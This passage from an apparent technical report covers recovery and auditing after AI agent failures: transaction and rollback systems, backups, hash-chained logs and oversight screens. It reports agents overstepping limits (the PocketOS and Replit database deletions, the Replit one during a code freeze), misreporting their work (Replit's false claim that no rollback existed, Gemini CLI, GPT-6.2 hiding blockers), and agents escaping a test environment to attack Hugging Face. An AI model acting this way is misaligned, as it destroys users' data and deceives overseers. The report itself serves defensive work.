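The paper describes this as 37–57 per cent success against 0–7 per cent for the two weakest methods, which slightly understates those methods' best results. The comparison favours Atomix because those two methods couldn't retry, so much of the gap comes from retrying after a fault. The snapshot method could retry, and it did about as well as Atomix on two of the three benchmarks. The fault rate was also high, as in a stress test. Mohammadi and colleagues put ordinary rates at 1–10 per cent.

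Task success doesn't measure the side effects an agent leaves behind, so a separate test of irreversible actions is more informative here. In 600 runs with two emails each, all 1,200 emails went out ungated when there was no protection. The snapshot method sent 1,351, because restoring the agent's state and retrying sent some emails twice. Atomix let none through its gate. Snapshots can therefore score nearly as well as transactions on a benchmark but do worse than no protection when a task involves email.

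The prototype keeps its record of earlier requests in memory, so a crash erases its protection against duplicates. It also runs as a single process, and one agent that hangs can block every other agent waiting for the same resource.

*Cordon*, the transaction design that holds outside effects until it has validated a whole task, pays more attention to crashes. It makes local changes in a shadow copy of the files and places outside actions in an outbox. Before committing, it writes a manifest of everything it is about to do. What it does on restart depends on how far the task had got:

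- If it had prepared the task but has no record of executing anything, it aborts.
- If it had executed some commands, it asks for a manual review, because it can't prove how far they got.
- If it was validating the task, it validates again.
- If it had started to commit, it compares the files with the manifest, and finishes the job if they are consistent or rolls back if they aren't.

It doesn't resend an email or payment that it may already have released unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

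*Cordon* compares its rollback with Git's commands for undoing changes, using five scripted agent failures run three times each. After Cordon's rollback, the task could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not resume in any trial, because these commands leave new files that Git isn't tracking. When Git's clean-up command was added, the task could resume in 12 of 15 trials. In the other three, the agent had changed file permissions, which Git largely doesn't record.

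In another test, Cordon stopped all 45 workflows in which an agent was about to do something forbidden, such as a mass deletion, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The same team designed the workflows and the stand-ins, so the result mainly shows that Cordon covers the risks it was built for. These guarantees also depend on the agent's actions passing through Cordon, which can't hold back or reverse a change made by a plugin it doesn't support.

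### Compensating from a log

Many harnesses can't hold back the effects of tool calls, because the agent needs each reply before it can continue. Perera and colleagues built RAC for this situation. It records every tool call in a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it uses the log to compensate for the whole run in reverse order.

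RAC requires each tool to be paired with the tool that reverses it. For example, a tool that books a flight is paired with one that cancels it using the confirmation number from the booking. A developer can specify these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's Model Context Protocol description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer them.

In the most demanding test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. Ordinary agents built with LangGraph failed every time, even with recovery instructions in the prompt. SagaLLM, in which a model plans the whole task and its compensations in advance, succeeded once. When Perera and colleagues switched to the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. There were too few runs to estimate reliably how often RAC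 would succeed in practice.

A system can also run far more compensations than it needs. When Perera and colleagues lifted SagaLLM's limits on a scheduling task with a permanent fault, it kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a live system, each one would have been a request to someone's server. They had repaired SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so the number may not be typical.

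RAC's weakest point is its assumption that tools with no known compensation have no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by pointing out that nobody can "unprint" a line of text, and that raising an error each time would disrupt ordinary work. But the tool that emails the customer has no reverse either, so RAC could finish its rollback and report success while the customer still has an invoice for a cancelled order. Atomix logs the missing compensation for a person to review, which gives an operator much more useful information.

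If the card charge goes through but the reply is lost, RAC records a failed call and may retry it. Its published procedure doesn't mention idempotency keys. The later rollback could also miss the first charge, because it works from the actions that the log lists as completed.

### When later work depends on an earlier step

An agent can often resume from a checkpoint just before the step that failed. This takes less work than starting over, but it goes wrong if later steps have already used the failed step's result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes times and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can go back and rerun the lookup, but the three people already have invitations for a time that may not be among the new proposals.

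DART is a recovery system that checks for this before it restores anything. A point in a subtask qualifies as a place to return to only if it passes four tests:

- The system can tell exactly which run of the subtask failed.
- The subtask had reached a complete result at that point.
- Returning there would repeat only that subtask.
- The rules for the subtask's outside effects allow a rollback.

DART then checks whether any committed later step has used the subtask's output. If one has, it blocks the rollback.

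Across 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, seven because of outside effects and five because of later work. An audit found no unsafe rollbacks and no unjustified blocks. In a scheduling task where a later step had already committed, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint failed every time. DART recovered by repeating one action, while a complete rerun took a median of 25.5 actions. However, people had to write and review the rules for each subtask beforehand. DART also responds only to failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout, so it wouldn't detect the stale calendar on its own.

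When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task. This is safe only if repeating the actions is harmless, although Yang and colleagues describe it as always safe. Rerunning the billing task would charge the customer again unless the new request used the original charge's idempotency key. An agent that deals with money should hand a blocked rollback to a person.

### What file checkpoints restore

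Most people who use agents will encounter restoration as a button in a coding tool. Several of these tools save checkpoints of the project's files and let the user restore one, but they differ in what they save.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code checkpoint covers changes the agent makes with its own file-editing tools, but generally not changes made by shell commands or helper agents. Suppose the agent edits a billing script with its editing tool, then uses the shell command `sed -i` to replace text in the ledger. Rewinding restores the script but probably not the ledger. The project would then be in a state that never existed during the run, and the new ledger may not work with the old script.

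Cline, another coding agent, saves the state of the files in a separate Git repository after every tool use, including commands. Its checkpoints include files that the project's own Git history doesn't track. According to an older version of Cursor's documentation, its checkpoints cover the agent's changes but not the user's manual edits, and the program deletes them automatically after a while.

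A wider checkpoint can undo more than the user intended. On Replit, a service for building and running apps, a rollback removes every change made after the chosen point and also reverts the database if the user selects that option. A user who goes back too far can roll forward again.

Restoring a checkpoint's file copies does not undo charges, emails or changes to rows in a remote database, so an operator still has to check the log for tool calls that reached other systems.

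### The PocketOS deletion

A backup is only useful after an agent's mistake if the agent couldn't destroy it too. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, learned this on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave full control over the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

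The backups disappeared with the volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation page lists the caveat that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy.

Railway recovered the data, but accounts of how and when differ. Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed all the volume's backups, and that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface and that Railway separately keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

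Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says it took about an hour. The 30 minutes start when Cooper and Crane got in touch, not at the deletion. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces it with Monday's date, so PocketOS was without its current data for about two days.

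If Railway used the disaster backups, they survived because the agent's token couldn't reach them. But Crane couldn't reach them either, and didn't know whether they would help. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a less fortunate customer describes on Railway's forum how they deleted the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A copy that only the provider can restore is better than none, but a company can't rely on it.

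Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. After the incident, the company extended this window to deletions requested by programs, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). An agent's deletion, previously irreversible, can now be undone within that window, whatever the agent intended. This probably does more good than adding another instruction to the agent's prompt.

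Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't protect data inside a database that is still running. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway's forum for help after a single database command destroyed a company's tables. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover deleted volumes, and that Railway can't reverse individual commands unless the customer has made backups. An agent with a database password could therefore cause much the same loss as the PocketOS agent without triggering the delay.

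Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends that customers also export the database regularly and store the copies outside the project. The credentials for those copies matter as much as their location, because if the agent can read a token that allows their deletion, they are no safer than the backups PocketOS lost.

### Restoring without erasing later work

The three-month-old backup got PocketOS running again, but it contained none of the bookings or customers added since January. People arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newest customers were missing from PocketOS's restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had their records and continued to bill them. The two systems no longer matched because only PocketOS's database had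 been restored to an earlier state.

Recovering the lost data can cause the same problem in reverse. Any booking a rental firm entered on the Saturday went into the restored database. The version Railway later recovered dated from the Friday, so somebody would have had to copy the weekend's bookings across.

It is usually safer to restore the old data next to the current data and copy back only what was lost. Railway offers this for PostgreSQL if the customer has switched it on beforehand. It creates a second database with the data as it stood at a chosen moment, while the original keeps running. If an agent has corrupted forty invoices, the operator can copy those forty rows back without changing anyone else's work.

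The same approach works for the ledger. The operator can compare the current file with this morning's copy and remove only the line for invoice 204, rather than restore the whole copy and lose the line a colleague added for invoice 205. The equivalent in Git is to add a new change that reverses the agent's, rather than reset the project to an earlier version.

After copying back selected rows, the operator still has to find out who relied on the wrong data while it was there. Suppose an agent lowered a customer's credit limit by mistake, and a colleague then turned down an order because of it. Restoring the limit corrects the row but doesn't bring back the order.

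Before restoring anything, the operator should also save a copy of the current state, including the damage. This copy contains the legitimate work done since the backup and may be the best evidence of what the agent did. The hosting company may not keep one automatically. Railway's *Backups* page states that a restore keeps the previous volume and any newer backups, but its PostgreSQL guide states that a restore keeps the volume and removes the newer backups.

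## Auditing what happened: the agent's account against independent records

A copy of the damaged data shows what an agent left behind, but not how the damage happened or who approved the action that caused it. An auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence to find that out. The agent's own account is usually the easiest to read, but it is the least reliable.

### Four kinds of evidence

For the charge of 1,200 euros, the auditor can look at the model's closing message, the harness's log, the payment service's transaction history and the customer's current balance.

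| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's message | What the agent told the user | Whether the charge took place |
| The harness's log | What the harness was about to send, and which replies it received | What the service did if the reply got lost |
| The service's history | Which charges and refunds took place, and when | Who approved them, and why |
| The current balance | How much the customer has paid overall | How the balance came about |

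Agreement between two pieces of evidence means little if one depends on the other. Suppose the agent had written "invoice 204 paid" in the ledger. The ledger would match the agent's closing message, but the same model would have produced both. Only the payment service's history could independently confirm the payment.

The service's history has a different weakness because it may not identify the agent. Perez describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The initial account described a single system that had strayed, but later investigations found about 1,200 agents, 700 of which had joined the attack. Reconstructing an incident like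 this requires records from both the agents' side and the service's side.

### When the final balance is right

Li uses two counts to separate a correct result from a correct history. For each required action, *x* is the number of times it took effect during the run, and *ℓ* is the number of those effects still in force at the end. The task succeeds if *ℓ* reaches the required number and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. The success counts as exactly-once only if *x* also never exceeds the required number.

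Three histories of invoice 204 lead to the same balance:

| History | Charges made (*x*) | Charges standing (*ℓ*) | Paid by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One charge | 1 | 1 | 1,200 euros |
| Two charges, one refunded | 2 | 1 | 1,200 euros |
| No charge, but a bank transfer | 0 | 0 | 1,200 euros |

An auditor who checks only the balance can't tell these histories apart. In the second history, the customer may have been 1,200 euros short for several days, and the company may have paid two fees. If the agent refunded the first charge, the receipt in the customer's inbox may be for the refunded payment. The auditor therefore needs the full list of transactions, including refunded and failed ones, which some services hide by default.

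### Agents that report success

Each agent in Li's tests ended its run with a structured report that gave a status and listed any operations whose outcome it considered uncertain. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain.

In many cases, such as a duplicate delivery, the agent had no way to know what had happened, so these figures don't measure dishonesty. After a timeout, agents behaved much the same whether or not the change had gone through. Their first action matched in 87 per cent of paired runs that differed only in that outcome, compared with 82 per cent of repeated runs of an identical situation. But an agent that received a timeout did know about it, and omitted it by reporting an empty list of uncertain operations.

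Automatic retries in the harness led to more duplicates in Li's tests, and they also hide those duplicates from the model. With retries on, the models made fewer tool calls (6.6 per run instead of 8.7), so the run would have looked tidier to anyone reading the conversation. A harness should therefore log every attempt it sends, not just every call the model requests.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and that the agent admitted to running commands without permission.

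The deletion doesn't rest on the agent's word. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly and called it unacceptable, as SFist (2025) reports.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit had no rollback function. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on repairing the damage agents cause. Replit's introductory documentation also gave good reason to doubt the agent because, as The Stack points out, it described the rollback function and stated that it covered database changes.

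SaaStr's article describes this as deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may therefore have presented a guess as a fact, which would have been nearly as harmful, since Lemkin might have given up on the data. Replit has since given the agent access to the documentation, which should help it answer questions about Replit's own features but not about other companies' services.

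The agent's own account needs checking too. It wrote to Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work", though he had been building the app for nine days, and that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. A model generates this kind of explanation afterwards, when asked, and has no stored record of what caused its action. No log can confirm that the agent panicked, but the explanation can still be a useful lead, because an auditor can check the log for empty query results just before the deletion.

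Recovering the data can also destroy evidence. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards the later conversation with the agent as well as the later changes. An operator should export that conversation before rolling back, and the harness's log should be stored where a rollback won't affect it.

### The files that Gemini CLI lost

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window, lost a user's files in the same month. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* points to Gupta's own report on the code-hosting site GitHub, which includes what Gupta presents as the full session. Gupta had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new one, and it took three steps:

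1. It ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.
2. It moved the files one at a time. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, as the AI Incident Database explains. Every file got the same new name and overwrote the one before it.
3. It listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete.

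Only the last file survived. The agent had checked that the original folder was empty, but that folder would have been empty whether or not the files had moved safely. Listing the new folder, ideally before the first move, would have revealed the problem.

When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly quotes Gupta's description: "Gemini's hallucinations collided with the file system's actual state." According to Slashdot, the agent eventually worked out that the command to create the folder had probably "failed silently".

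Vanlightly would not want an agent in this condition to attempt a repair, and the case supports that. An agent plans its repair from its own account of what it did, so if the account is wrong, the repair may do further damage. Here, another move command could have overwritten the one remaining file. A person, or a separate program working from the actual state of the disk, should take over.

### Ignorance and misreporting

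Gemini CLI appears to have reported the model's mistaken conclusion. A model can also leave out a problem it encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

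On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model's behavior can therefore improve while its reporting of that behavior gets worse. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions, but other harnesses may not include those instructions, and a model may not always follow them.

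To tell ignorance from misreporting, an auditor needs to know what text the model had received before it wrote its report. Suppose the agent's closing message states that it charged the customer, and the payment service has no such charge:

- If the harness had given the model a success message, the model reported what it had been given, and the fault lies in the harness or the service.
- If the harness had given it only a timeout, the model claimed more than it knew.
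- If the harness had given it a final refusal, the model misreported a known outcome.

This comparison shows what information the model had, but not why it wrote what it did. The model may have overlooked one line in a very long conversation. Many harnesses also replace older parts of long conversations with a summary, which may have left out the refusal. The log should therefore preserve what the harness sent to the model before the closing message, because the full history may contain text the model no longer had.

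### An audit record for the charge

*Always-On Agents* proposes that a system with lasting state should be able to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted. For a tool call that makes a persistent change, an auditor needs the following:

- **Authority:** who approved the action, what exactly they approved, and which credential the harness used.
- **Request:** the tool, the exact arguments, the target account and the idempotency key.
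- **Times:** when the harness recorded its intent, when the service committed the change and when the reply arrived.
- **Receipt and result:** the service's own identifier for the change, and how somebody classified the outcome.
- **Later undo:** any refund, deletion or restoration that reversed the action.
- **Links:** which earlier entry each entry refers to.

Suppose the operator resolves the missing charge by resending it under its original key. The next day, the company learns that the customer had cancelled the order and refunds the money. The record might then contain these entries:

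| No. | Time | Written by | Entry | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:58:10 | Approval tool | Dana approves one charge of 1,200 euros to customer 77 for invoice 204 | – |
| 2 | 12:00:00 | Harness | About to send the stored request to the live account, with key K1 and the billing agent's credential | 1 |
| 3 | 12:00:40 | Server monitor | Harness process ended | 2 |
| 4 | 12:05:00 | Operator | No charge in the service's list; outcome unknown | 2 |
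| 5 | 12:20:00 | Operator | About to resend the stored request with key K1 | 2 |
| 6 | 12:20:01 | Recovery tool | Service returns charge C881, captured at 12:07:30 | 5 |
| 7 | 09:15:00, next day | Operator | About to refund C881 with key K2; order cancelled | 6 |
| 8 | 09:15:02, next day | Recovery tool | Service returns refund R412 | 7 |

Entry 6 shows that the original request went through late, at 12:07:30, and that the resend created no second charge. The operator's finding at 12:05 was therefore correct when they made it. If the operator had replaced "unknown" with "paid" instead of adding an entry, a later auditor might wonder why anyone sent a charge again after it had already succeeded. The customer's balance now shows no payment, but the record shows that the company held 1,200 euros of the customer's money for most of a day.

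The approval should identify the exact request, for instance by including a hash of it. Otherwise the record can't prove that Dana approved this amount, since the approval screen may have displayed only the agent's summary. The record should name the credential but leave out the secret, because anyone who can read the log could use a secret stored in it. In the PocketOS deletion, the credential's name would have identified the token that Crane had created for managing web domains.

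The links matter because the times come from different clocks. If the payment service's clock runs ten minutes slow, the service will date the charge to 11:57:30, before anyone approved it. The links still show which request produced the charge.

If the record includes the agent's reason for acting, it should label that reason as the agent's account. The reason may help explain a mistake, but it isn't evidence that anyone approved the action.

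### Append-only logs and hash chains

An auditor can rely on these entries only if nobody has changed them since. Append-only storage lets entries be added but not edited or deleted. Vanlightly recommends it for agents' data more generally, because a correction then appears as a new entry and leaves the original in place. The agent should have no credential for the log, since it could otherwise delete its own audit trail by accident.

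An administrator may still be able to get around the storage rules. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is a hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Each hash covers its entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier entry. If somebody changes the amount in entry 1 from 1,200 euros to 120, the stored *h*₁ no longer matches the entry. If they recalculate *h*₁, *h*₂ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

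A computer can recalculate a chain of eight entries almost instantly, so somebody who can rewrite the entire log can also recalculate its hashes. The chain protects against that person only if a copy of a recent hash is kept where they can't change it. If the company's outside accountant receives *h*₈ by email, any altered version of the first eight entries will produce a value different from the accountant's copy.

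Even then, somebody can rewrite or delete entries made after the last outside copy. Deletion works because cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The longer the company waits between sending out hashes, the more entries are exposed.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If a harness records a failed charge as successful, the chain is still valid. The chain can't reveal events that were never logged either, such as a charge the agent made from a shell script.

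The auditor has to compare the log with the service's records in both directions. They look for a charge matching each intent record, which reveals intended charges that never happened, and for an intent record behind each charge, which reveals unlogged ones. If the service lists 41 charges from the billing agent in a month and the log contains intents for only 40 of them, one charge bypassed the log. This works best if the agent has its own credential. If it shares one with the company's website, the auditor can't easily tell which of the two made the unmatched charge.

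### How rarely research systems offer rollback

The last two entries in the example were possible because the payment service offers refunds. Researchers have studied how agents remember information much more than how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting state. Only 27, about 6 per cent, exposed any rollback mechanism. Auditing appeared in 88 and the retrieval of stored information in 269.

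The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person classified a sample of the works, 19 were marked as involving rollback by at least one coder, but only 11 by both. The survey doesn't cover all the literature, and its searches targeted rollback and related topics, so the share in the wider literature could well be lower.

The count also covers more than database engineers mean by "rollback". It includes reverting an agent's internal memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is what matters to a customer who has paid twice, but according to the survey it is rarer than the total suggests.

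None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The experiments on Atomix and DART did measure recovery, but from failed tool calls, which is a narrower problem.

A small pilot in the same survey suggests that missing records are hard to reconstruct later. It tested whether systems met 15 duties, such as respecting a withdrawn permission or a deletion request. A language model given the full history met 7, while a program that kept explicit records of permissions, deletions and reversals met all 15. The survey's team designed both the test and the program, so the perfect score is unsurprising, and the models were small. Still, the model could not reliably work out from the full history which permissions and requests were in force, so recording the authority for an action when it takes place is safer.

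### Logging law and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in addition to its rule on stopping. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

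The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

Meeting these duties would not guarantee a usable audit of the billing task. The Act states the purposes that logs must serve, but it lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A log could plausibly comply and still lack the idempotency key or the service's receipt. Six months may also be too short, because companies often have to keep accounting records for years.

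The law must also specify who may see the logs. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop a system depends. Without such a right, outsiders may have to accept the company's account of its agent.

Programs name their log fields differently, which makes it hard to follow one run across several of them. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, addresses this with common names for model requests, agent runs and tool calls. It makes recording a tool's arguments and results optional because they can contain sensitive data, so a harness with default settings may log that the charge tool ran without logging the amount. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of their records, which is enough for measuring speed but unsuitable for finding one missing charge. The international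 standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun work on a more general standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970.

### How much to record

The case for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will need. An auditor needs the text the model received to tell whether the agent misreported something or didn't know about it. The result of an ordinary lookup can also matter if it led the agent to charge a customer.

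But a full recording of the billing agent would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and each extra copy could leak. European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and in many cases gives people a right to have it deleted. *Always-On Agents* points out that deletion conflicts with ledgers that nobody can change.

A company can reduce the conflict by storing personal details separately and putting only a hash of them in the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain. A plain hash of an email address isn't enough, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. The company should combine the details with a long random value before hashing them, and delete that value along with the details. Some information, such as the amount of a payment, may have to be kept for accounting.

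The amount of data in a full recording depends largely on the harness. In Li's tests, OpenAI's Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) per task, compared with 12,000 for a minimal harness. Because a harness typically resends the conversation with every request, a log of complete requests stores the same text many times. Storing each piece of text once, with a list of the requests that included it, takes much less space and preserves the same evidence.

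A reasonable compromise is to keep the two kinds of record for different lengths of time. The eight entries for invoice 204 take up little space and contain few personal details, so the company can keep them as long as its accounting records. It can delete the full conversation much sooner, once somebody has matched every persistent change against the service's records and no dispute is open. If a charge is still unknown, the company should keep the conversation until somebody has resolved it.

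## What an oversight interface should show after an interruption

An operator who opens the record of an interrupted run has to choose what to do next, often before anyone knows everything that happened. They can check again, wait, repeat an action, continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information, undo something, or hand the problem to somebody else. Even with a complete log, the operator still has to make this choice, so the screen should show which options are safe given what is still unknown.

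### Acting while several states are possible

The recovery planner that Zhu and colleagues built makes this choice for an agent, and a person with a pencil could follow the same method in a small case. Besides its list of possible states, the planner starts with the approved task, its deadline and its budget. After each action, it keeps every state that fits the reply. If *B* is the set of possible states, *a* the action and *o* the reply, the new set is

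*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B* and reply(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, and reply(*s*, *a*) is the reply the service would then give. A reply includes its time and whether it is final.

The planner rejects any action that would add a violation in even one remaining state, whether immediately or when requests already in transit take effect. It may report the task complete only if every remaining state meets the goal and would still meet it after all those requests arrive.

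Suppose the harness sent the charge of 1,200 euros without an idempotency key. The payment service has the same limits as in the earlier example, 90 seconds for a request to commit and another 120 for the charge to appear in the list. The harness crashed at 12:00:40. At 12:01 the operator reads the list and finds no charge, which leaves three possible states:

| Action at 12:01 | Request lost | Request in transit | Committed but not yet listed | Safe in all three? |
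|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a new charge | One charge | Two charges | Two charges | No |
| Tell the customer that the payment failed | True | Soon false | False | No |
| Record in the ledger that the company issued the invoice | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Wait, then read the list again | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Yes |
| Report the charge as complete | False | Not yet true | True | No |

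The ledger line can go ahead because it records only that the invoice exists. If it recorded a payment, it would have to wait too.

At 12:04:10, when both limits have passed, the operator can tell from a second reading of the list whether the charge went through. If the charge is there, the operator can mark it as complete. If it isn't, the request was lost and a new charge is safe.

The completion rule also covers a case that someone checking only the balance would miss. Suppose a colleague had sent a second charge at 12:03:30. A list with exactly one charge at 12:04:10 would look right, but the colleague's request might still be in transit. Nobody should mark the task complete until 12:07:00, when the limits for the second request have passed.

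If a service publishes no limit, the planner marks the request as unsettled until there is evidence to settle it. The planner can't certify completion while the request is marked.

### How well the method worked

Zhu and colleagues first compared the planner with simpler methods on 37 cases drawn from 20 invented scenarios. The planner, two sets of fixed rules, and a method that looked only one step ahead all used the same safety check, and each completed 28 cases with proof. The planner saved 4 of the 192 units of imaginary fees that one set of rules spent, but took about 9.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.14. A company designing an operator's screen could therefore probably start with written rules for each service instead of a planner.

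The next experiment tested whether the planner's advice helped language models. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and a description of the available actions, and once with the planner's recommended next action as well.

Across the 58 pairs of runs, the models reached 30 certified completions with the advice and 9 without it. In 21 pairs only the run with advice succeeded, and the reverse never happened. With advice, unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123, and false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76. A safety check blocked the unsafe proposals in both conditions, so the check, rather than the advice, prevented the harm.

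In the runs without advice, the models had accurate evidence but kept proposing actions that it didn't justify. This is a reason for the interface to show permitted next steps beside the evidence rather than leave the reader to work them out.

The experiment is only weak evidence about human operators, because the readers were models and the scenarios were invented. The planner also had a complete model of each service, including how every future attempt would turn out in each possible state, which no payment company could supply. All the additional completions came from 8 of the 19 scenario families, and the planner's developers had already worked with those families. The experiment also didn't test simpler advice, such as a plain list of permitted actions, which might have helped just as much.

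### Labels for different outcomes

Joshi proposes that every tool call a person saw start should later appear exactly once as finished, failed or not run. The harness should match each result to its call by an identifier. If it instead assigns each result to the oldest open call, it will swap the results of two calls that finish out of order.

This rule prevents rows that stay open forever, but it has no label for a charge whose reply got lost. A harness could follow the rule and still show that charge as failed. An operator needs finer distinctions, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

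| Label | When to use it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The harness can prove that no request left | Waiting for a change that can't come |
| In flight | The service has confirmed the request but hasn't finished it | Sending the request again while the first one waits |
| Outcome unknown | A request may have left, and no evidence settles what it did | Treating a missing reply as a failure |
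| Partly committed | Some of the intended changes exist | Repeating or abandoning the whole batch |
| Committed | The authoritative record shows the change | Repeating finished work |
| Undone | A rollback or restoration removed the change | Relying on a change that no longer exists |
| Compensated | A later action offset the change | Assuming that the change never happened |

A card charge that the bank declined fits none of these labels. The harness sent the charge, the bank's answer is final, and no money moved. It should have an eighth label, "refused", because the operator can stop waiting but should find out the reason before trying again.

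The interface should show an action and its reversal in separate rows. If a refund request times out, the charge should still be marked "committed" and the refund "outcome unknown". A single row that changed to "refunded" when someone requested the refund would hide the fact that it may not have gone through.

The heading for the whole run should also be accurate. Joshi recommends recording exactly one reason for every ending and showing it unless the run finished normally. If a harness handles an error internally and then stores the run as "completed", the run's history hides the error.

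### What to show beside each label

The screen should give the source and time of the last check for each label, because a label is only as reliable as its evidence. For example, "No charge in the payment service's list, 12:05" is much more informative than "not found".

The source matters because people readily believe a log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one run, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

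Plans can mislead in the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who relied heavily on an agent's plan as an accurate account of the work it had done. A recovery screen should therefore show the plan and the agent's closing message separately from records of actual changes.

An oversight interface can show the intended value next to the observed value, as in TaskVM, a prototype that Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Task-State Governance*. When the intended date of a meeting changes, the observed date stays the same until a separate check of the application confirms the change. However, TaskVM checks what the application displays, and a new date on a booking page does not prove that the airline has processed the refund.

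The screen should show separately whether a late effect is still possible, because a second copy of the request can be in transit even after a charge has committed. Where the service publishes a limit on how late a request can take effect, the screen should show it as a time, such as "not after 12:04:10".

The interface should next show the remaining work and what each step depends on. It should state exactly what each permitted next step does, because a button marked "Retry" could mean resending the stored request under its original key or creating a new charge. Resending may be safe when creating a new charge isn't.

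The interface should show deadlines on the same screen as clock times. A queued payment may be cancellable for only a few minutes, a deleted storage volume may be recoverable for 48 hours, and an idempotency key may stop working after a day. The harness could have sent the charge anytime between 12:00:00 and 12:00:40. To protect against a duplicate charge, the screen should count a required wait from the later time and the time left on an expiring option from the earlier one.

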